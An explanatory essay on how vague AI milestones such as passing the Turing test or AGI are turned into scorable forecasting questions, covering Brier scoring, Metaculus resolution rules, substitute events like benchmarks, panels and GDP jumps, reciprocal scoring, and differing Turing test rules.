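# Turning a vague AI milestone into a forecasting question, and what the rewriting loses

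## Why a vague milestone has to be rewritten before it can be forecast

People answer a forecasting question by giving probabilities for whether or when a future event will happen, and their forecasts are scored once the answer is known. Questions about artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a milestone that people care about but describe imprecisely, such as "AI passes the Turing test" or "artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives". In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. AGI loosely means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Both milestones are too vague for a forecast to be scored, so a question writer first has to replace them with events that someone can check. This step is called operationalisation, and the substitute is rarely exactly what people wanted to know about.

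### From question to score

Four platforms host much of this activity. Metaculus asks users for probabilities and combines them into a community forecast, a median that gives recent entries more weight. Manifold is a prediction market, mainly in play money, where users can create their own questions. Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade with cryptocurrency. Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange that sells contracts on future events for dollars. On a market, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents for a share that would pay a dollar works as a forecast of roughly 30%.

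Forecasting questions have much the same parts everywhere. The headline gives the rough topic. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine the answer, and they usually name a resolution source, such as a contest, a leaderboard or a published report. Forecasters enter probabilities and can change them until the question closes. A resolver (a person, a panel or the platform itself) then compares events with the criteria and declares the result. On Metaculus, the resolver is normally a site administrator, who follows the criteria and treats the background text as context.

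Only after that can anyone compute a score. The best-known rule comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. For a single yes/no question, the simple form of his rule is

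$$(p - x)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose Ruth gives an 80% chance that AI will pass the Turing test by 2030, and Omar gives 30%.

| Forecaster | Probability | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
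| Omar | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

For scale, a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and the Metaculus community forecast scored 0.108 on the questions that resolved in 2021. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every number here and gives a range from 0 to 2.)

The rule also rewards honesty. If Ruth believes the chance is $q$ and reports $p$, her expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest exactly when $p = q$, so exaggerating or hedging makes her expected score worse.

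This scoring works only if $x$ has a value. Suppose that in 2029 a machine fools most judges in five-minute chats, but specialists always identify it within an hour. Fair readers of the question could disagree about whether it has passed the Turing test. If it has, Ruth is the better forecaster by a wide margin; if it hasn't, Omar is. The formula can't be used to settle which reading is right. Setting $x$ to 0.5 as a compromise would be worse than useless, because whoever had said 50% would get the perfect score.

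A vague milestone causes problems even before the question resolves. A forecaster might give 90% on the loose reading and 20% on the strict one, and think the resolver is equally likely to adopt either. Her best answer is then 55%, which matches neither of her beliefs about AI. A median of many such answers is hard to interpret.

### What happens when the wording fails

Metaculus deals with such cases by giving no score. A yes/no question there can end in four ways:

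- **Yes:** events met the criteria in the time allowed.
- **No:** events conclusively failed to meet them.
- **Ambiguous:** nobody can establish what happened, because reports conflict or the expected information is missing.
- **Annulled:** what happened is clear, but the question cannot handle it, because the criteria did not foresee the outcome or because an assumption behind the question failed.

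The last two were a single category until April 2023, when Metaculus split "annulled" off from "ambiguous", so an older question marked "ambiguous" may have failed for either reason. If two newspapers printed different vote counts from the same Turing test, the facts would be in doubt and the question would be ambiguous. The question about the machine of 2029 should be annulled instead, because everyone can read the machine's transcripts and the fault lies in the words "pass the Turing test".

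Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and reach different, reasonable interpretations, they cannot both be scored fairly. Administrators therefore follow the written text where they can, though disputes over wording and intent still arise, and void the question where they can't. But voiding can distort forecasts when a question has a clear way to resolve "yes" and no clear way to resolve "no". A forecaster who notices this should answer close to 100% whatever she thinks of the event, because if it doesn't happen, the question will be voided and her score won't suffer.

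Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, ran into the same problem when it looked back at old forecasts of ten years or more to see how accurate they had been. It learned little, and imprecise wording is first on its list of reasons. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score. A 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" at some point between 1971 and 1991 is harder, because it came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, an AI milestone of the sort people still argue about. The wording leaves unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else.

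Some vague forecasts can still be judged as written, because every reasonable reading leads to the same result. This is no longer true when machines satisfy the loose readings but fail the strict ones, which is also when people most want an answer.

A forecasting question needs a source for checking the outcome as well as a precise definition of the event. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers checking it for Open Philanthropy found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

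### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test (or clarity test) to catch bad wording in advance. Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and every instrument reading. A question passes the test if this person could answer it without first asking what it means. In Howard's later teaching, the clairvoyant knows all events and measurable quantities, past and future, but has no judgment. That last condition matters most, because it stops the question writer from relying on the clairvoyant to interpret unclear terms.

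"Will AI pass the Turing test by 2030?" fails at once. The clairvoyant has the transcript of every conversation that any machine will ever hold, and still has to ask:

- Which version of the test, and how long does each conversation last?
- Who are the judges, and do they know that they should try to expose the machine?
- What share of them must it fool, and over how many trials?
- Does a private test inside a company count if nobody publishes it?
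- Does "by 2030" mean before the year begins or before it ends?

A more precise question asks whether the organisers of a named contest will announce on their website, before January 1, 2030, that a computer program has won the top prize. The clairvoyant can answer it by checking the website. The wording still has gaps (the contest might close before then, for example), but they are small and a writer can fill them. However, the subject has changed from what machines can do to what the organisers of one contest will announce.

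Alan Turing made a replacement of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" and considered defining its terms by their normal use. He rejected this because he argued it would mean answering the question with a statistical survey like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed replacing the question with another that was "closely related to it" and used "relatively unambiguous words".

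The new question was based on a party game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, questions both, receives typed answers, and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The interrogator's error rate with the man gives the machine a pass mark, which "Can machines think?" lacked.

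Turing's wording implies that any substitute event must be clearer than the original and must also stay close to it. In his opening passage, he asserts that his substitute is close to the original but doesn't show it. He does show that it is clearer, though he leaves open how many rounds to play, how long they last and how skilled the interrogator should be. A numerical prediction later in the paper fills in some of these details.

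### Rigour against relevance

The two demands conflict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has faced this problem for years, most visibly as co-leader of the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The tournament's questions were precise. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

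In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Rigorous questions pass the clairvoyance test and resolve within a set time. Relevant questions bear on what policymakers argue about, such as the stability of the eurozone or China's intentions, but they can't be entered in a tournament. Organisers therefore ask about Spanish bond yields, or about a clash between the Chinese navy and the Philippines, and a policymaker can reasonably give little weight to any single answer.

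Metaculus advises question writers against asking "When will the United States collapse?" because it is ambiguous, and recommends asking for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. The second question is clearer, but a country can lose freedoms without collapsing, and a forecaster with a firm view on collapse may have no idea what score to predict.

Questions written by software also tend to be about whatever is easy to check. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that earlier automated systems relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which limited the questions' variety and usefulness. Open Philanthropy's staff have the opposite problem. Most of the forecasts in their grant write-ups are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are close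 to impossible, or too expensive, to state precisely. The forecasts stay relevant, but the organisation can learn less from them. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists cost and doubtful relevance as the two obstacles to the wider use of tournament methods in practical decisions.

One way around the trade-off is to keep the vague wording and name a judge. Open Philanthropy describes a Metaculus question on whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to settle it, and a panel of three physicists would vote if the two disagreed. Tetlock mentions a similar method, in which forecasters predict whether an expert panel will later consider Russia more aggressive than before. Both methods resemble the survey that Turing dismissed, with experts in place of the public.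 They produce an $x$ that a scoring rule can use, but a forecaster now has to predict the judges as well as the event.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose scoring teams on how well they predict each other's forecasts. This gives feedback within days on questions that may take decades to resolve, or that never will. It cannot show that the forecasts are right, because the teams may share a mistake.

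The other way is to ask many rigorous questions related to the one that matters. To gauge China's intentions, Tetlock suggested a cluster of questions about naval confrontations, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that such incidents might not mean the country was becoming more aggressive. Tetlock agreed, and said only that the answers should strengthen one side of the debate.

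How far a given question tips it is something that Karger and colleagues try to measure. Take an outcome $X$ that people care about and a checkable earlier event $A$, and ask a panel for the probability of $X$ if $A$ happens and if it does not. Their evidence ratio is, in essence,

$$\frac{\left|\text{mean } P(X \mid A) - \text{mean } P(X \mid \text{not } A)\right|}{\text{average standard deviation of the forecasts within each branch}}$$

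In one illustration, $A$ is an AI system scoring above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030, and the next event is annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045. The probability of such growth is 45% if the system reaches that score and 10% if it does not. If the standard deviation were ten percentage points in each branch, the 35-point difference would give a ratio of 3.5. When $A$ is the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, the probability of such growth is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

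This is useful because it makes the question writer guess how much relevance the rewriting has kept. But the ratio reflects forecasters' beliefs about the link between $A$ and $X$. If they all overrate what a programming benchmark implies for the economy, the ratio will be high even though the question is a poor guide.

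## Choosing the event that will stand in for the milestone

Question writers have tried five kinds of substitute event for AI milestones: a result in a named contest or test, a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems), a public declaration by a person or company, a vote of an expert panel, and an economic outcome. Two Forecasting Research Institute projects provide a real example of each kind. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, it had 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts and superforecasters about AI every month since the summer of 2025.

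| Kind of event | The question, in short | Who settles it | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | In which year will AI win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad? (XPT) | The institute, from reports of AI systems' results | After one of the yearly contests |
| Benchmark | When will an AI model succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more? (LEAP) | The institute, from another organisation's published measurements | When that organisation updates its results |
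| Declaration | Will Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists by 2030, by 2050 or by 2100? (XPT) | In effect, Bostrom | Whenever he makes up his mind |
| Panel | Will more than half of LEAP's panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists? (LEAP) | The panelists | At the first survey after a majority is convinced |
| Economy | Will world output in some year up to 2100 be more than 15% above its previous peak? (XPT) | The institute, from economic statistics | Months after the end of the year in question |

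### Contests and benchmarks

The Olympiad question was settled in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which are benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. Forecasters learned within three years that they had been too cautious, which was possible only because the events were so narrow.

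But an Olympiad medal leaves out nearly everything that people mean by AGI. The problems are short, they have known solutions, and school pupils solve them in two sittings. A system that does well on them may be unable to choose a research problem or keep a company's accounts for a year. The companies that build AI also have considerable influence over the date, because they decide whether to attempt the problems and how much to train their systems on old ones. The word "win" also has to be defined, since the Olympiad gives its medals to pupils. The institute counted a gold-medal-level performance as a win.

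LEAP's benchmark question uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

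A benchmark can give feedback very quickly, and a score in hours shows partial progress that a medal would not show. However, the measurement covers only software tasks. A model with an eight-hour horizon might still be a poor negotiator, and a worker who fails one time in five would not keep most jobs for long. METR can also influence the result somewhat by choosing the tasks and models, as can developers by training on similar tasks.

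A writer who relies on someone else's measurements must also decide whether the question is about the reported result or the thing being measured. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* distinguishes forecasting a source from forecasting the "true answer". A question on when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic is about the organisation's behaviour, while a question on whether 2021 will be the hottest year according to NASA is really about the temperature. Metaculus assumes that question authors want the true answer unless they stress otherwise. If METR later found a mistake in its tasks, a question about its published figure and a question about the model's ability might need different answers.

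### Declarations

The XPT asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave medians of 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%, respectively. The AI specialists gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five of them answered.

The attraction of such a question is that nobody has to define AGI in 2022 for a world that nobody in 2022 can picture. Bostrom can look at whatever exists in 2045 and use his judgment. The drawback, as with any named judge, is that forecasters have to predict him as well as the milestone. If $M$ is the milestone and $S$ is the substitute event, then

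$$P(S) = P(M)\,P(S \mid M) + P(\text{not } M)\,P(S \mid \text{not } M)$$

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2050. She gives Bostrom a 70% chance of saying so in time if it exists, and a 5% chance of saying so if it doesn't. Her forecast should be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%. Someone who reads this as her probability of AGI will underestimate it by 16 percentage points. The same calculation applies to every substitute event, but here both conditional probabilities depend on one man's caution, his private idea of AGI and his willingness to speak. He was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for how it resolves if he dies.

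Metaculus advises writers to avoid questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words. Its example of a poor question is when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. Public figures under pressure tend to choose vague or softened language, and forecasters then argue about whether it counts. Metaculus makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, but "AGI" is neither. A company would be a worse choice than Bostrom, because claiming to have built AGI might please its investors.

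A question can also resolve against the facts if the source it relies on stays silent. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a prediction market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to confirm the details, so the market resolved "no". Gil points out that who is hurt by such a mismatch depends on who expects it. Traders who hadn't expected the silence lost money, but their prices had been useful forecasts of a launch. If they had expected it, they would have kept their money, but their prices would have forecast what the department would confirm rather than whether North Korea would launch.

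Forecasters can also pay for the answer they want. Gil quotes a trader's account of a Polymarket question on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Deleting tweets lowered the count, so someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and promised more if he deleted a batch, which he did. At least one person made $30,000 on the market. Bostrom may be harder to persuade, but people have a reason to try when one person's statement can settle a question.

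### Panels

A panel makes the outcome less dependent on one person. LEAP asked participants for the probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which they would expect this if it happens (the experts' median was 2050). The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
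- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Without the definition's fixed year, workers who use AI would keep raising the standard that AI has to beat. The cost limit rules out a system that can replace a lawyer only at a million dollars an hour. "Commercially available" rules out a model that its developer keeps to itself, though many people would say that AGI had arrived once such a model existed. The definition also excludes physical work, so a system could qualify without being able to control a robot that changes a tyre.

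The panelists will have to judge this without a complete test, because nobody will try a system on every task in every office job. Some may vote from a short version of the definition, such as the one in a footnote to the institute's own article, which defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version sets the bar at the best human instead of the 90th percentile and has no cost limit. Metaculus's checklist includes an item meant to catch this problem, which is to check whether a headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria.

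Whoever selects the panel has the most influence over the result. Few of today's panelists will still be voting in the 2090s, and more sceptical recruits could delay the answer by years even if AI progressed the same way. The panelists are also among the forecasters, so they are partly predicting their own votes. Metaculus doesn't allow polls of users in the comments to settle a question, which removes the most obvious form of this conflict. The resulting date is when the majority became convinced, which may be well after the system went on sale.

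Votes are also easy to confuse with probabilities. Another LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that even the "slow" scenario was close to AGI, so no scenario fit the view of a panelist who expected much less. Critics also pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid".

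The average answer for a scenario can be very different from the chance that it gets the most votes. If every forecaster is certain that 23 panelists in 100 will choose "rapid" and 77 will choose "moderate", the average answer for "rapid" is 23%, but its chance of getting the most votes is zero. LEAP's AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that the vote will pass a threshold.

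### Economic outcomes

People care about AGI partly because it could transform the economy, so a writer can skip the definition and ask about the transformation. The XPT asked whether, by 2100, world real GDP in any year would exceed 115% of the highest figure for any earlier full year. In symbols, with $G_t$ for output in year $t$, the condition is

$$G_t > 1.15 \times \max_{s<t} G_s$$

The comparison with the previous peak excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If output fell from 100 to 80 in a war and then recovered to 95, growth in the recovery year would be almost 19%, but the question would not resolve "yes".

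A 15% jump in world output is probably the hardest of the five conditions to manipulate. A government can exaggerate its own growth, but many governments would have to lie at once to fake a jump that large. It is also the slowest condition to be met, because companies would have to adopt the technology before statisticians could measure the effect. AGI could exist for years without meeting it if regulation held the technology back or only a few firms used it.

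The 15% jump leaves out the AI part of the milestone, and very cheap fusion power could in principle produce the same jump. Hadshar reports that after the tournament the institute asked participants about "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as any scenario with that 15% jump. The superforecasters' median was 3.8%, but in the same survey they gave the jump itself only 3% by 2100. AI specialists gave 15% to the version with the AI label and 5% to the plain version.

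Those answers can't both be right, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. At least some participants seem to have responded to the phrase "transformative AI" and paid little attention to the definition under it. If so, a question writer has to be careful about the name as well as the criteria.

### Screening a draft question

The AI Forecasting Dictionary is an online reference for people who write forecasting questions about AI. Its page *Best practices for question writing* lists six ways a question can go wrong and gives short examples.

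*Ambiguity* comes from terms with several meanings, such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge". *Underspecification* occurs when the criteria don't cover something that happens, even if every word is clear. For example, a question might resolve "yes" if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. Those criteria don't cover an article that finds the software is better in a few settings and worse in most.

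A *spurious resolution* occurs when an event satisfies a question's wording but isn't what the question's writer had in mind. The Dictionary gives the example of a question on whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. It could resolve yes if the US government took over Ford to protect car manufacturing, because Ford has a division that researches self-driving cars.

A *trivial pathway* is harder to spot, since the question may resolve correctly without anyone learning anything about AI. One example is the question of when a program will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human, which seems to be about how well AI can reason about physics. Few researchers were entering the yearly contest, and in some years the scores had fallen, so the answer depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would bother. Another is how much practice the best AI player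 of Dota 2 would need in 2020, which mostly depended on whether OpenAI would build a new one.

*Failed parameter tuning* means choosing a number or date that leaves forecasters with little to disagree about. A question on when AI could do 100% of jobs may have a very different answer from one on 99.999%, because a few odd occupations, such as the Dictionary's example of underwater basket weaving, could remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons. A threshold can also make the answer obvious, as in a question on whether the world will invest less than 100 trillion dollars in AI research in a year.

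The Bostrom question shows why the choice of date matters. If Bostrom has not affirmed AGI by 2030, the superforecasters' 1% will get a Brier score of 0.0001 and the AI specialists' 9% will get 0.0081, so both groups will look excellent. If he has not done so by 2050, the scores will be about 0.04 and 0.21. The later date distinguishes the groups much better, but it means waiting 20 more years.

The Dictionary's last item is *wrong incentives*, where the best-scoring answer is not the forecaster's honest one. For example, if the question is whether AI will have killed everyone by 2040, no forecaster will be alive to receive a score for a "yes". She can only receive the score for a "no", which is $p^2$, so her best answer is $p = 0$ whatever she believes.

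Here is an invented draft with all six faults:

> Will a leading AI lab have a system that can do all human jobs by 2030, according to a major newspaper? If no major newspaper has covered the matter, the question will be annulled.

| Fault | In the draft |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Leading", "major" and "do a job" all have several reasonable meanings. |
| Underspecification | Two newspapers might disagree, or the lab might need a separate system for each job. |
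| Spurious resolution | A newspaper prints a chief executive's boast without checking it. |
| Trivial pathway | The answer depends on which stories editors choose to run. |
| Failed parameter tuning | "All" jobs by 2030 is so demanding that nearly everyone will answer close to zero. |
| Wrong incentives | Newspapers rarely report that something has not happened, so a "no" may turn into an annulment. Forecasters then gain by answering too high. |

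A better version might read:

> Each December, a named panel of 30 labour economists will be asked whether one commercially available AI system can do at least 90% of the tasks in at least half of the occupations on a published list, as well as the average worker and at no more than five times the cost. Will more than half of the panel agree in a poll held before January 1, 2031? If not, the question resolves "no".

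The new version is longer and much duller. It also now depends on a panel and has the weaknesses of panels. The thresholds of 90% and one half are guesses, and the writer should try them on a few forecasters to see whether opinions differ. Outsiders can help find the remaining gaps. Gil notes that Polymarket has offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in its criteria.

A draft can pass all six checks and still have little to do with AGI. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", a method of finding near-term events that would change people's estimates of a distant one. Its researchers interviewed 24 people to generate questions about risks from advanced AI. Using a cluster of questions, as Tetlock suggested for China's intentions, makes the faults of any one substitute matter less. Gil warns that this leaves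 forecasters with less attention for each question, and that they may care less about a question the further it is from the one that interests them.

### When there is nothing to check

Sometimes no event is a suitable stand-in, because the answer may come too late to be useful or no source may ever be able to supply it. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" that would rule on such questions by its own judgment, but the council would still have to wait for something to rule on. Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-run questions, doesn't require an outcome.

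This is the method of Karger and colleagues in which teams predict each other's forecasts. The organisers choose forecasters with excellent records, divide them at random into separate teams and ask each team for the other's median. As soon as both have submitted their answers, the organisers can compute a score such as

$$(r_A - m_B)^2$$

where $r_A$ is team A's prediction and $m_B$ is the median of team B.

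Team A minimises its expected score by reporting the median it expects from team B. Team B's members come from the same pool, have similar skill and can read the same evidence. If they are trying to get the right answer, team A's best guide to their median is its own careful estimate of the truth. Honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, since nobody can do better by changing only their own answer.

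Another equilibrium is for everyone to answer 50% without trying, since anyone who expects the others to do this can earn a perfect score by doing the same. Karger and colleagues therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Keeping the teams apart and choosing people who care about the answer both help.

Less obviously, the scoring rule can also discourage forecasters from using the most valuable thing they know. Suppose Omar has noticed a flaw in the usual argument for early AGI and believes the chance of AGI by 2050 is 20%. If he expects the other team to miss the flaw and say 45%, his best answer is 45%.

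Karger and colleagues call this a "silver standard", with real outcomes as the gold standard. They would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict objective indicators. To check this, they propose "shadowing", in which forecasters who answer a question about an event also predict the other team's forecast of it. Once the event resolves, the organisers can see whether people who did well on one measure did well on the other. They cite their own earlier work, in which the two measures correlated highly, at least in the short run. That is encouraging for questions that resolve within months, but the method is meant for questions that resolve in decades, for which nobody can run the comparison yet.

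XPT results give some support to the idea that a skilled group's median forecast is worth predicting. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants' median was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. It was no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend.

But forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% probability. If two teams of them had each given that forecast and predicted that the other team would too, both would have received a perfect reciprocal score of 0. Once AI reached gold-medal level, their Brier score would have been about 0.95, close to the worst possible.

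The tournament's long-run forecasts have the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of risk. This may be because good judges see less danger, or because people with views near the middle of a group find it easier to guess where the middle is. Short-run accuracy on real outcomes doesn't help decide between these explanations, because its correlations with the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero.

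More discussion doesn't reliably produce agreement either. On the Bostrom question, Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates fell by 42% over the tournament, while the spread among the handful of AI specialists roughly tripled. A good reciprocal score would be easier to get among the superforecasters, whether or not they had converged on the right answer.

Self-resolving markets apply a similar idea to trading. The closing price, instead of the event, determines what traders earn. Suppose the price for "AGI by 2050" is 40% and Ruth moves it to 60%. One way to pay her is by how much closer she brought the price to its final value $f$:

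$$(0.4 - f)^2 - (0.6 - f)^2$$

She gains 0.08 if the market closes at 70% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 30%. Later traders have seen all the earlier trades, so the final price should contain more information than any price before it, which in theory makes it a reasonable stand-in for the truth. The last few traders need a different payment, such as a flat fee, because otherwise they could set the price that decides their own reward. Closing the market at a random time makes it harder to know who they will be.

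The problem with a self-resolving market is that a trader profits from anything that sways later traders, whether evidence or rumour. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared such situations to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. In an ordinary market, someone who thinks the crowd is wrong can bet against it and wait for the event, but here she profits only if the crowd comes round to her view before the close.

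## Writing criteria for the Turing test

A resolver can at least count the verdicts in a Turing test, because each judge ends by saying which participant is the machine. But the count depends on choices that Turing mostly left open. A question writer has to set the length and medium of the conversations, the number of judges and trials, and the pass mark. The writer also has to specify what the judges are told to do, what they may ask and how much they know about AI, as well as who the confederates are (the humans who take part alongside the machine) and what instructions they get.

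### Four versions of the rules

Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. This was the closest he came to setting a pass mark. He meant the figure as a forecast, but others have used it as a pass mark. In its coverage of a 2008 contest, TechNewsWorld reported that a computer must convince 30% of the judges to pass the Turing test, and that a program called Elbot had come very close by convincing 25%.

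That contest was the Loebner Prize, which began in 1991 and has since ended. Its silver medal, worth $25,000, was for a program that could pass as human in typed conversation, and no program ever won it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* takes the rules of the 2018 final from archived web pages. The final had four judges, four programs, four humans and four rounds. In each round, each judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one human. A program had to fool half of the judges to win silver.

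Other accounts of the prize differ. A judge who described his experience in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* put the threshold at three judges out of four. The BBC (2015) reported that a bot that fooled half the judges would win the $100,000 grand prize and end the competition. In 2008 the conversations lasted only five minutes. A question about "the Loebner silver medal" therefore needs to name a year and include that year's rules.

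The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, a wager known as the Long Bet. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The judges rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank equals or beats the median ranks of at least two of the humans.

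Matthew Barnett, who had already asked forecasters about the Long Bet in 2020, wrote the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). He defines a "long" test as one in which the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. In an "informed" test, every judge and every confederate has an expert's understanding of current AI and how it fails. In an "adversarial" test, the judges do their best to identify the machine, and the confederates to show that they are human.

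| | Turing's prediction (1950) | Loebner silver medal (2018 rules) | Long Bet (2002) | Barnett's question (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 minutes | 25 minutes per round, shared by a program and a human | 2 hours with each candidate | At least 2 hours |
| Judges | "Average" interrogators, number open | 4 | 3, chosen by a committee | Experts on AI, number open |
| Confederates | 1 | 4, one in each round | 3, all strangers to the judges | Experts on AI, number open |
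| Medium | Typed text | Typed text | Typed text | Any that allows natural language |
| Pass mark | Interrogators are right at most 70% of the time | At least 2 of 4 judges are wrong | 2 of 3 judges say "human", and the median rank matches or beats 2 of 3 humans | At least half the judges rate the machine more human than at least 20% of the confederates |
| Repetition | A rate over many games | One contest | At least 3 trials | One test |

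The table doesn't show how the confederates' instructions differ. In the Long Bet, confederates only have to respond in as human a way as possible, and they may invent their life stories. Catching someone in a false detail about their job therefore doesn't help a judge tell whether they are human. Barnett's confederates fail collectively if the machine passes, so they have a reason to volunteer things that would be hard for a machine to say.

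Some definitions have also become harder to apply. Kurzweil and Kapor require every judge and confederate to be a human whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether an implant or an external computer. This requirement was probably easy to satisfy in 2002. By 2029, the committee may have to decide whether the requirement rules out a judge who uses a chatbot to draft her questions.

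A question that says only "a Turing test" could resolve on an experiment without any conversation. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people and AI models judged responses from humans and AI models. More than 3,800 people took part, each giving a single judgment. A study like this can have a very large sample without letting judges ask follow-up questions.

### How often a perfect imitator passes

A pass mark can be checked before anyone runs the test. Imagine a perfect imitator, a machine that no judge can tell from a human, so that every verdict is an independent guess. A good pass mark should let it through nearly every time. Under the Loebner rule, it has a 1/2 chance of fooling each judge and must fool at least two of four:

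$$P(\text{silver}) = \frac{\binom{4}{2} + \binom{4}{3} + \binom{4}{4}}{2^4} = \frac{6 + 4 + 1}{16} = \frac{11}{16}$$

The chance is about 69%, so a perfect machine would miss the medal almost one time in three. If it has to fool three judges, according to the Canterbury account, the chance falls to 5/16, or 31%.

Turing's 70% threshold is much easier for a perfect imitator to meet, because the interrogators need to be wrong only 30% of the time and will be wrong half the time. With ten interrogators, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 95%, and with a hundred, the imitator is almost certain to pass. But a machine can also pass when interrogators identify it correctly in two games out of three.

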